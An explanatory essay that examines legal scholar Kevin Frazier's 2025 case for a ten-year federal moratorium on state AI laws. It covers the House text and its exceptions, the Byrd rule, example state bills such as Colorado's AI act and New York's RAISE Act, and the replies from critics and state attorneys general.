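# Kevin Frazier on the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

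## What the moratorium would have done, and Frazier's part in the debate

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed H.R. 1, a large budget bill that its supporters called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Subsection 43201(c), the AI moratorium, would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing most laws written specifically for artificial intelligence. It never took effect because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to take it out of the bill.

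Congress had passed no general AI law, while state legislators had introduced many AI bills. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas School of Law, and Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, were among those alarmed by this. In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in a little over four months, the vast majority of them at the state level. Some of them would only have ordered studies or promoted the use of AI. But supporters of the moratorium feared that if even a fraction passed, a company would have to follow a patchwork of differing and possibly conflicting state AI laws at once. Frazier became one of the moratorium's most active defenders in print.

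### What the House text barred

For ten years from enactment, the text that the US House of Representatives passed would have barred states and localities from enforcing their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" three kinds of technology that had "entered into interstate commerce".

The bill defines an AI model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs, such as the language model underneath a chatbot. It defines an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI, which would include the chatbot itself or a car that steers with the help of AI. An automated decision system is a computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation that replaces or materially influences a human decision, as a program that ranks job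 applicants would.

This last category is broader than the others because it includes processes that don't involve AI in the ordinary sense. A process can qualify if it is derived from "statistical modeling" or "data analytics", as an old-fashioned credit-scoring formula arguably is. Frazier and Thierer called the definitions broad in their question-and-answer guide for R Street, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025).

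The moratorium would have restricted what states could "enforce", so legislatures could have gone on passing AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, acknowledged this, but in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* she doubted that many would bother with laws they could not use. The text also has no cut-off date, so a law already on the books in 2024 and a law passed in 2030 would both have been unenforceable until the ten years ran out. The legal scholar Alvin Hung makes the same point about existing and future laws in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), but he quotes the shorter wording from the committee stage and goes too far in writing that the provision barred state AI laws "entirely", since there were exceptions.

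The House text would have left states free to enforce a law that

- has as its primary purpose and effect either to remove legal obstacles to AI and ease its deployment, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, permitting and zoning so that people can adopt AI more easily;
- imposes no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax and so on), unless federal law imposes that requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions;
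- charges no fee and demands no bond, unless the amount is reasonable, reflects cost and falls equally on comparable non-AI systems.

Separately, states could have enforced any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

A generally applicable law is one that treats AI like any other product or practice, and much of the later argument was about whether such laws would survive the moratorium. The official text oddly joins its three conditions with "and", so a law has to meet all of them. Only the criminal-penalty exception, which follows an "or", applies separately. Frazier and Thierer present the items in their guide as alternatives, any one of which would save a law, and they omit the criminal-penalty exception.

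A state ban on deceptive trade practices is the usual example of a generally applicable law. On Frazier and Thierer's reading, the ban survives because it treats a company that lies about its chatbot like a company that lies about any other product. Read literally, the exception does not cover the ban, because helping AI was not the primary purpose of enacting it. The state would have to argue instead that a general fraud law does not "regulate" AI systems and so falls outside the moratorium.

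That is a decent argument. The guide notes that courts sometimes presume Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear, though lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly displaces state law. There is also evidence of intent. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the provision, said at a hearing that states would be free to use their laws on fraud and deception so long as those laws did not target AI specifically. A court might well have reached Frazier and Thierer's result, but it would have had to rely on the opening words of the ban and the aims of its sponsors, because the exception as drafted does not lead to that result.

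### Testing a state law against the text

Colorado's AI act, passed in May 2024, illustrates how to apply the provision. As of May 2025, the act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It would require companies that develop or deploy "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing or loans.

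The Colorado act regulates at least one technology the moratorium covered, and probably two, since a system that screens loan applicants is both an AI system and an automated decision system. Companies sell such systems across state lines, so they have entered interstate commerce. The act's primary purpose is to protect consumers, not to ease the deployment of AI. It imposes a substantive requirement, a duty of care, on AI but not on comparable non-AI systems. The criminal-penalty exception does not apply, because the state attorney general enforces the act through civil penalties. Colorado could therefore have kept the act on its books but not enforced it until 2035. Cantwell and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a privacy lawyer at the professional association IAPP, both named it as a law the moratorium would reach. Zweifel-Keegan did so in *Policy analysis*, working from the committee's version.

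By contrast, the moratorium would not have blocked Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law, at least on the reading that protects general laws. That law applies to a lender who turns down applicants because of their race, whether a loan officer or a program made the choice. Frazier and Thierer advised states to legislate this way. In their guide, they suggest that instead of passing a law against AI-driven discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its general anti-discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use. This example seems to fail because automated decision systems are one of the three categories the moratorium covered, so a rule that singles them out would be exposed to it even if the rule never mentions AI. A safe version would have to bind human loan officers as well.

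Other laws would have survived only in part, because the criminal exception protects a provision only "to the extent that" breaking it carries a criminal penalty. A state could still have prosecuted people who spread sexual deepfakes, but victims could not have sued under an AI-specific statute. Cantwell counted several civil deepfake laws among those the moratorium would have blocked, including an Arizona law that fines people for deceptive deepfakes of political candidates, but acknowledged that a Washington State law on fabricated intimate images might be exempt as neutral.

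Privacy law was another such case. Cantwell listed 17 states whose privacy statutes let consumers opt out of "profiling", the automated evaluation of a person's finances, health, behavior and the like. Zweifel-Keegan expected the moratorium to suspend these rules and leave the rest of each statute in force. People who had written privacy bills disagreed about the effect. Steve Elkins, the Minnesota legislator behind that state's privacy law, told IAPP that the moratorium would probably block its profiling provisions, although they do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Collin Walke, who had led similar efforts in Oklahoma, did not expect the moratorium to affect existing privacy laws.

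Some laws name no technology but were plainly written with AI in mind. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 forbids copying an artist's voice without permission by any technological means, and legislators passed it because AI had made the copying easy. It is unclear whether such a law counts as "generally applicable." Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, reports that researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found no case law that does much to clarify the phrase in this setting, and expects different courts to give different answers. The moratorium would clearly have covered laws like Colorado's, but for laws nearer the boundary, states and companies would have had to sue to find out.

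### A ban on state laws inside a budget bill

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law. Courts sometimes have to infer that Congress intended this, for instance when nobody could obey both laws. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that federal law displaces certain state laws. Frazier and Thierer's guide classifies the moratorium as express preemption. Their earlier article had used the term more narrowly, for a uniform national standard that replaces state rules, and had offered a moratorium as the fallback if Congress could not agree on one. The House text matches that fallback, because it set no federal AI standard for companies, though it left Congress and federal agencies free to write one later.

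The House attached the moratorium to a budget bill so that the Senate could pass it by simple majority. Republicans had a Senate majority but not the 60 of 100 votes an ordinary bill usually needs to overcome a filibuster. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for fiscal legislation, avoids the filibuster by limiting debate.

The Byrd rule limits that shortcut by keeping provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous". The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on the objection, and if it succeeds, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable to two of the rule's six tests, which require that a provision change federal spending or revenue and that the change be more than "merely incidental" to some other aim.

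This explains why the section of the bill containing the moratorium also gives the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Zweifel-Keegan inferred that the committee was preparing to argue that a patchwork of state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and so make it harder for the government to buy. He predicted that critics would find this argument contrived. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, told reporters he did not know whether the moratorium would survive the Byrd rule, Fortune (2025) reported on May 16.

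The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the moratorium's text on May 11, took it up on May 13 and approved it on May 14. (Cantwell's summary dates the approval to May 13, the day the session opened.) According to DLA Piper, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium as a "giveaway to big tech" and lost. Before the full House voted, Republicans added the phrases "limiting, restricting" and "entered into interstate commerce", along with an exception for criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, then dropped it.

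### Frazier, Thierer and what they published

In 2025 Frazier was a senior editor at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and the first person to hold the University of Texas School of Law's fellowship in AI innovation and law. Before that he was an assistant professor at St. Thomas University College of Law and a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, according to Texas Law's *Contact the AI Innovation and Law Program*. He now directs the school's AI Innovation and Law Program, co-hosts the AI policy podcast Scaling Laws and remains an editor at Lawfare. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made him an adjunct research fellow in February 2026. He is also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies.

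Thierer was Frazier's most frequent co-author on the subject, and the two were still publishing together in February 2026. In May 2024, before the House proposed its pause, Thierer had called for a learning-period moratorium, a time-limited halt to AI-specific rules while lawmakers study what is needed. His proposal, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium*, would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator and any new licensing scheme. This would have restricted the federal government as well, whereas the House text bound only the states. The House text was also harsher on the states in one respect, because it would have suspended AI-specific laws already in force. Frazier and Thierer's own May 2025 article describes a pause on new AI regulations.

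Frazier's main writings before the Senate vote run as follows.

- May 9, Lawfare: the article on the thousand bills, with Thierer. They urge Congress to preempt state AI regulation outright or, failing that, to adopt a learning-period moratorium.
- May 21, Reason, a libertarian magazine: Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move*, by Frazier alone. He defends the ten-year pause by imagining that three pending state bills all become law.
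- May 28, Governing, a magazine about state and local government: Governing's *Why the Feds — Not the States — Should Take the Lead*. Frazier rests the case on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce and on national security.
- June 3, R Street: the latest update of the guide, with Thierer, in 18 questions and answers.
- June 30, the National Law Review, a legal news site: National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025). On the day before the Senate vote, Frazier compares the state AI laws to the trade quarrels among the states before the Constitution.

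The first article came out two days before the committee released its text and one day after Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had asked witnesses at a hearing about a "learning period moratorium". Zweifel-Keegan called the article well-timed and took Cruz's question as a sign that members of the two chambers had been coordinating. This doesn't prove that the article shaped the bill, whose text was presumably well advanced by then, but it became a standard reference for the case in favor, even among opponents. A reply on the New York State Senate's website, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, credited the article with laying out "the Big Tech position" well. Frazier probably would not have chosen that label, since he repeatedly emphasized the difficulties of small startups.

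Unlike the other four pieces, which are advocacy, the guide is largely neutral. Most of its answers explain procedure or report what "proponents" and "opponents" contend, and its account of the Byrd rule presents the opponents' case fairly. It becomes less neutral toward the end, when Frazier and Thierer respond to a question about whether the moratorium would stifle experiments by the states. They say in their own voice that a national AI market needs some limits on state-specific regulation.

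## Frazier's case for a ten-year pause

Frazier's practical argument for the moratorium is that complying with many separate state AI laws would cost too much, and that small developers and the people who could use their products would bear most of that cost. He makes this argument most fully in his Reason article, which builds on his Lawfare article with Thierer.

### The patchwork and who pays for it

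The thousand AI bills that Frazier and Thierer counted came to almost eight a day. They objected mainly to two kinds. The first kind would put safety rules on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California's legislature had passed one such bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts had introduced others. The second kind would make companies guard against algorithmic discrimination, as Colorado's act does.

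These bills relied on open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions", and they defined "developer", "deployer" and sometimes AI itself differently. A company selling one product nationwide would have to work out which definitions it met in each state, then guess how each state's courts would interpret "reasonable care". Frazier and Thierer also mention that lawmakers from more than 45 states had formed a working group to write a uniform discrimination law. This weakens the argument about a patchwork of state laws, because companies would have faced the same rule in many states if the group had succeeded. Frazier and Thierer think that rule is a bad one, but that is a separate objection.

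Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a firm of ten people has to read the same statutes as a firm of ten thousand. Frazier expected Google or Microsoft to absorb the cost of 50 sets of rules, while small labs and university teams would have to take money from research to pay lawyers and follow legislative trackers. Even some opponents of the House text accept this. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) grants that federal preemption would spare startups high compliance costs.

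Frazier also cited UTHealth Houston, a health care system that used AI to identify and rebook patients who were likely to miss appointments, which saved hundreds of thousands of dollars and kept up their care. Other tools help doctors find early signs of cancer in colonoscopy data. Frazier argued that if only the richest labs could afford to comply, such tools would arrive late or not at all, and people in precarious circumstances would lose most. He called his alternative "mutually assured innovation", meaning the states would jointly accept one national path so that the benefits reached everyone.

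The hospital examples don't fit the argument very well. A program that predicts missed appointments is not a frontier model, so bills about frontier models would not cover it, but a law like Colorado's, which covers important decisions in health care, might. Frazier also doesn't estimate how much state laws would cost the economy, though his National Law Review essay cites forecasts of AI-driven growth that range from about 1.8 percent over ten years to 14.5 percent over five.

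Competition with China is the last part of the case. Frazier and Thierer quote Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who warned that the United States would not be competitive if it regulated as Europe or California does. This argument depends on the earlier ones, because China gains only if state laws slow American developers. A duty to test frontier models might slow them, but it is hard to see how a ban on deepfakes in political advertising would.

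### Three bills and one developer

Frazier knew that defenders of state regulation thought such fears inflated, so in Reason he asked readers to imagine that just three pending bills became law: New York's RAISE Act, Rhode Island's S 358 and California's SB 813. Their requirements would have differed greatly between, for example, a large lab that has spent $150 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and a startup that has spent $2 million on its own smaller model.

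New York would have required the most of the large lab. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required it to write and publish a safety protocol before releasing the model, keep detailed test records, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The lab could not have released a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through crimes the model commits largely by itself. The startup would have had no obligations, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, or were setting out to do so. The bill also exempted universities doing academic research. Frazier's worry about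 small labs and university teams therefore does not apply to this bill, at least directly.

Rhode Island's bill dealt with payment after an accident. Its House companion, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have made developers strictly liable (liable even if they had been careful) when a model injured someone other than its user through conduct that would count as negligence or another legal wrong if a person had done it. This liability would have applied only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The state's press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), treats the House and Senate bills as one measure.

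Frazier was troubled by the bill's presumption that the AI had whatever mental state the law required. But the presumption would have applied only if a person acting the same way would have had that mental state, and the developer could have rebutted it. Frazier also leaves out that the developer could have escaped liability by showing that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. That defense makes the bill closer to an employer's liability for a careless employee than to ordinary strict liability. The startup would again have been too small for the bill to cover.

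Under California's SB 813, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defense against lawsuits for injury or property damage, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Amendments later reduced the defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. Frazier describes the certifiers' powers and suggests that California "might mandate" particular methods of risk assessment, but he doesn't mention the legal protection. The committee's account describes no requirement for either the lab or the startup to apply for certification.

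The large lab could have obeyed all three laws, since none of them forbade what another required. But their duties would have added up and partly duplicated each other. The New York auditor and the California certifier would have examined the same model against different criteria, and a California certificate would have given the lab no defense in a Rhode Island court. Frazier and Thierer had predicted this kind of duplication, with labs hiring different auditors in different states. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that a company serving the whole country has to meet the strictest rule in force anywhere. If New York had found a model too risky to release, the lab would have had to build a separate version, stay out of New York or hold the model back everywhere. The example therefore supports "costly" better than "contradictory"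 for the large lab, and supports neither for the startup.

Rhode Island's bill was already in trouble when Frazier wrote. A Senate committee had held it for further study on March 18, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists no later action in *SB 358* (2025). Its House sponsor introduced a new version in 2026 that does support his fear. *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) drops the size threshold, so it would apply to anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model, including startups and hobbyists. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the trade group TechNet, warned that it would discourage open-source development. BillTrack50 (2026) records that a committee held this version for study too, on March 26.

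California's bill became law on September 9, 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists the final votes as 67 to 6 and 39 to 0. Legislators had rewritten the bill almost completely. A state agency will designate independent organizations to assess AI risks, and its first tasks are due by January 1, 2028. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no shield against lawsuits. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

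New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. In her signing memo, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Frazier makes a similar complaint about vague standards. Hochul signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and copies much of California's frontier AI law, which took effect a year before New York's. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

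The two states still differ in some ways. New York, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives 15 days. Cooley nevertheless thinks a single compliance program for both is feasible. A lab can satisfy both states by reporting within 72 hours everywhere, which is inconvenient for a company of that size but hardly the "compliance nightmare" Frazier described.

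### Weak enforcement and lasting rules

Frazier doubted that states could enforce laws like these competently. States would need specialized auditors, technically skilled lawyers in the attorney general's office, and judges able to decide what counts as reasonable care in building a model, at a time when AI experts were scarce. He expected enforcement to be late and uneven, and thought it might fall on those least able to defend themselves.

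Part of this argument has independent support. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) think federal agencies will find it far easier than states to attract people who can evaluate frontier models. But they expect states to do better in fields such as housing and insurance, where states already know the local markets. The argument also supports a federal regulator more than it supports a pause, because the same attorneys general and judges would have needed much the same expertise to apply general consumer protection and negligence law to AI during the moratorium. New York has since put a new office of its Department of Financial Services in charge of the RAISE Act and will charge large developers for the office's running costs. Whether that is enough will not be clear until the office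 begins work in 2027.

A further claim, which Frazier made on the eve of the Senate vote, is that early rules are hard to undo. If New York passed the RAISE Act, he wrote, the auditors it required would resist repeal in order to keep their business, and established labs would resist it because the rules kept competitors out. By then the example was out of date. The version the legislature had passed that month, the amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), no longer contained the audit. (Cooley dates its removal to 2026, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* identifies the text without the audit as the one the 2026 law replaced.)

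SB 813 would have supported Frazier's argument better. Its sponsor, Fathom, told the California committee that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) also reports growing industry support for independent evaluation and notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now wants mandatory outside testing of frontier models. This support could mean that large labs like barriers to entry, but it could also mean that they have become more worried about the risks. The industry was also divided, with several technology trade associations opposing the bill.

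Early rules have not proved very permanent so far. Colorado's legislators postponed their act to June 30, 2026, before it took effect, and New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90 percent within months of its signing. Neither case is a full test, because no auditor or lab had yet built a business around the rules. But Frazier himself had predicted in Reason that support for strict state laws could erode once residents saw other states doing better without them. That prediction is hard to reconcile with his claim five weeks later that such laws become entrenched. If voters notice and legislatures respond, letting states experiment is much less dangerous than he feared.

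### Why preemption came first

Frazier and Thierer's objection to a patchwork of state laws leads them to prefer a national standard to a learning-period moratorium. A standard would give companies one set of definitions and duties, while a moratorium would remove state rules without settling what should replace them. As a fallback, a pause would still let companies develop their products and lawmakers study which problems needed new law. They called the details of any later federal rules "secondary" to immediately taking regulatory powers away from state and local governments.

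In the National Law Review, Frazier described the learning he had in mind as town halls, educational programs and a national conversation that went beyond technology executives, but the House text provided for none of these.

Frazier and Thierer's precedents for preemption were the Copyright Act of 1976 and the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred state rules that kept companies from providing telecommunications services. Both belonged to larger federal schemes. Their precedents for a moratorium were the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and localities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce and internet access, and the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight while the industry was young.

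These laws show that Congress has paused lawmaking to help a new market grow, but neither closely resembles the House text. The 1998 act limited the states' power to tax, not their power to protect people from harm, and the 2004 act restrained federal regulators. They also raise doubt about whether such pauses are temporary. Congress made the internet tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight pause will have lasted about 24 years if it ends in 2028 as scheduled. Those who benefit from a moratorium have as much reason to defend it as auditors have to defend an audit rule.

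Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress displaces state law, it usually puts a federal rule in its place. One case in their history, airline deregulation in 1978, might have helped Frazier more than his own precedents. Congress cut back federal regulation of the airlines and also barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services. Even then, federal aviation safety rules stayed in force.

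The pause in the Lawfare article would have stopped only new AI rules, while the House text also covered existing ones. Frazier and Thierer cited an R Street filing for the point that enforcement of existing laws would continue under their pause. Haykel judged that the House text would probably have voided an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and a Utah law requiring businesses to disclose some uses of generative AI. Frazier and Thierer had praised Utah's light-handed AI office. In Reason, Frazier defended the House version as a pause on "state legislative action" without discussing the difference between the two pauses, although an argument about the next thousand bills does not by itself justify suspending laws already in force.

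### Bill counts, costs and the predicted chill

Most of the thousand bills failed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* cites a count by the tracking firm MultiState of 1,136 bills in 2025, of which states enacted 136. Only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Frazier and Thierer later put the year's figures higher, at more than 1,200 bills proposed and more than 180 passed. The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found 210, about 20 of which had passed. The most common subject in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* was governments' own use of AI.

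The laws that passed were also narrower than Frazier and Thierer had feared. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's, and a broader one in Connecticut never reached a House vote, as IAPP's *US State AI Legislation* recounts. Texas legislators narrowed their own bill before passing it. Still, the number of laws passed can understate the burden, since one California law can bind every large lab and startups have to track even the bills that never pass. Many narrow laws can also make a patchwork. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, describes the year that way in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025).

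The evidence on cost is thinner. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported a moratorium, cites a projection that the lack of a uniform federal privacy law costs the economy $98 billion to $112 billion a year. It also cites a study in which regulatory burdens acted like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.4 percent. The first figure is about privacy law, and the study is about regulation in general. They make it plausible that a patchwork of AI laws would be expensive, but they don't measure the cost of any AI law, and the privacy figure would be a poor guide to the cost of laws that apply only to the largest developers.

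Events since July 2025 are not enough to show whether state laws discourage investment. California's frontier law took effect only in January 2026, and New York's is not yet in force. Frazier could be right even if the largest labs do well, because he was worried about startups that never get founded, which nobody can count directly. A better test would compare new AI companies, or the products on offer, in states with and without a given law, before and after it took effect. There is some evidence against the prediction that conflicting laws would multiply quickly. Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025 that this had not happened, and New York has since moved toward California's rules. But the threat of federal preemption, which remained after the Senate vote, may explain some of that restraint, so states might act differently if Congress left them alone.

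### A narrower pause

Some critics accepted much of Frazier's reasoning but rejected the breadth of the House text. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, the journalist Gideon Lichfield (2025) agreed that the three bills in *Reason* would burden developers and favor the technology giants. But he pointed out that most state AI laws limit how people use AI, not how companies build it. He compared the two to telling drivers how fast to go and telling Ford what cars to make. He would have paused rules on developers and let states regulate uses freely, because he thought 50 experiments were a better way to learn than none.

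This fits Frazier's evidence better than the House text does. The three-bill example, the China argument and the claim about scarce expertise all concern the development of powerful models, and none of them is a reason for Illinois to stop enforcing a rule about hiring software. However, the line between building and using AI is not always clear. Colorado's act regulates both, and a rule about hiring software can force the software's maker to redesign it.

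Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise see model development as the strongest case for federal action, because it is a national industry with large economies of scale. But they disagree with Frazier about timing. They argue that Congress does best when it steps in after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched, and that it can move fast when it has to. Vermont's labeling rule for genetically modified food had been in effect for less than a month when Congress replaced it with a weaker national one. Frazier's case for acting in 2025 assumes that Congress would be too slow to do the same for AI. Congress's failure to agree on any general AI law gives that assumption some support, but it is also a reason to doubt that Congress would have used a ten-year pause to write one.

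## State officials' objections and Frazier's replies

State officials doubted that too, and most of those who wrote to Congress in May 2025 wanted the moratorium removed from the bill. The largest group wrote through the National Association of Attorneys General on May 16. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, so the moratorium would have taken away some of their powers. StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium* counts 40 signatories. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) gives 39, possibly because it leaves out Raoul. The figure of 49 in PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) looks like an error.

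Eight state legislators and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied to Frazier and Thierer in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues). They accused the two by name of exaggerating the costs of regulation and ignoring the costs of having none. Lawfare, which had published Frazier and Thierer's article, ran a version of the reply on May 19. That version, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025), kept the case against the moratorium but left out the passage about Frazier and Thierer.

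In the same rebuttal, the legislators expected the United States and China to end up with similar models because they use similar methods and data, and they thought trillion-dollar companies would barely notice the cost of state rules. They added that China had caught up despite regulating AI more heavily at the national level than the United States does. This is a fair answer to the claim that regulating AI means losing the race, but China's rules are national, so the example offers little evidence about the effects of a patchwork of state laws. The wealth of the largest companies also doesn't address Frazier's worry about startups.

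Colorado's two best-known officials on the subject, both Democrats, disagreed about the moratorium. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the state's AI act in 2024 while asking Congress to override laws like it, backed the moratorium. KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025) reports that he would have preferred a pause shorter than ten years. His office told the Reason Foundation, in a statement published in *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*, that the purpose was to give Congress time to write a "true 50-state solution". Frazier accurately cited Polis as an ally, but Polis wanted a shorter pause that would end in a federal law.

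Attorney General Phil Weiser signed the May letter, although he also wanted Colorado to delay its own act. His separate letter to congressional leaders, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, belongs to a later dispute, though it is sometimes read together with the May letter. In it, Weiser quotes a sentence from a second joint letter, which MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025) dates to November 25. He also accepts that Congress should override state law in most areas once it has passed a strong federal framework that state attorneys general can enforce.

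Frazier's columns and guide from before the Senate vote mention neither of the May letters, so he answers the objections in general terms. He and Thierer also debated the moratorium with the policy researcher Scott Babwah Brennen on a Federalist Society podcast, which the R Street Institute lists as *Tech Roundup Episode 27*. Frazier usually credited state lawmakers with good intentions, but other supporters of the moratorium criticized the officials directly. Longe and Barkley (2025), writing for the James Madison Institute, accused the attorneys general and their allies of "protecting turf".

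### Protection under existing law

The attorneys general objected that the moratorium would remove state laws without replacing them, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected" from the harms of AI. They had in mind laws against AI-generated explicit images, election deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and AI-powered spam calls, as well as rules that make companies tell customers when they are talking to a machine.

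Frazier based his reply on attorneys general's own statements. The Massachusetts attorney general had advised in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. The attorneys general of California and New Jersey had published long lists of existing laws that cover AI harms. In March, before the moratorium appeared, Frazier (2025) had argued in *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?* that attorneys general enforcing such laws were the public's best protection.

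His best example was a Texas case involving Pieces, a company whose AI product summarized patients' records for at least four major hospitals in the state. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the product was much less accurate than advertised. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to correct its accuracy estimates and make sure hospital staff knew the product's limits. Paxton used the state's ordinary law against deceptive practices, and the moratorium, at least as its sponsors understood it, would still have let him do that.

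So the attorneys general exaggerated when they wrote "entirely unprotected." They also wrote before the House added its exception for criminal penalties, which would have exempted many laws against explicit deepfakes. But they were right that some AI-specific laws protect people in ways that general laws don't.

Utah's disclosure law for generative AI was already in force, and an article on Fox News praised it as one of several creative state solutions. Without the disclosure law, Utah could still have used its general deception law against a company that passed off a chatbot as a person. A company that didn't tell customers they were talking to a chatbot would have been harder to pursue, because the state would have had to show that the silence misled them about something that mattered to them.

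Existing laws leave a wider gap for election deepfakes. Suppose someone posts a fabricated video of a candidate admitting to bribery a week before an Arizona election. The video sells nothing, so consumer protection law probably doesn't apply, and civil rights and product liability law aren't natural fits either. The candidate could sue for defamation but probably wouldn't win before the vote. Arizona's deepfake law deals with this situation directly, but the moratorium would have blocked its civil fines.

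Frazier conceded in Reason that "some gaps may exist" and urged legislators to review existing laws before writing new ones. But under the moratorium, a state that found a gap could have filled it only with a criminal law or one that treated AI like everything else. Frazier's own March article mentions a gap of this kind. It cites South Dakota's attorney general, who lobbied for a new law on computer-generated child sexual abuse material and then enforced it, as an example of attorneys general doing their job well.

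More than 140 civil rights and consumer groups also warned, in the National Consumer Law Center's *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025), that without transparency rules, states would often be unable to enforce even general laws on negligence and discrimination. If a program rejects a woman's loan application because of her sex, she has a good claim under ordinary anti-discrimination law, but she may never find out that a program was involved or what it measured. Frazier knew that consumers struggle to report AI harms and that many attorneys general lack technical staff. He proposed better complaint systems, training and funding, which would help people who already suspect that something is wrong. By September 2025, in the *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) to a House subcommittee, he was encouraging states to require disclosure in particular contexts.

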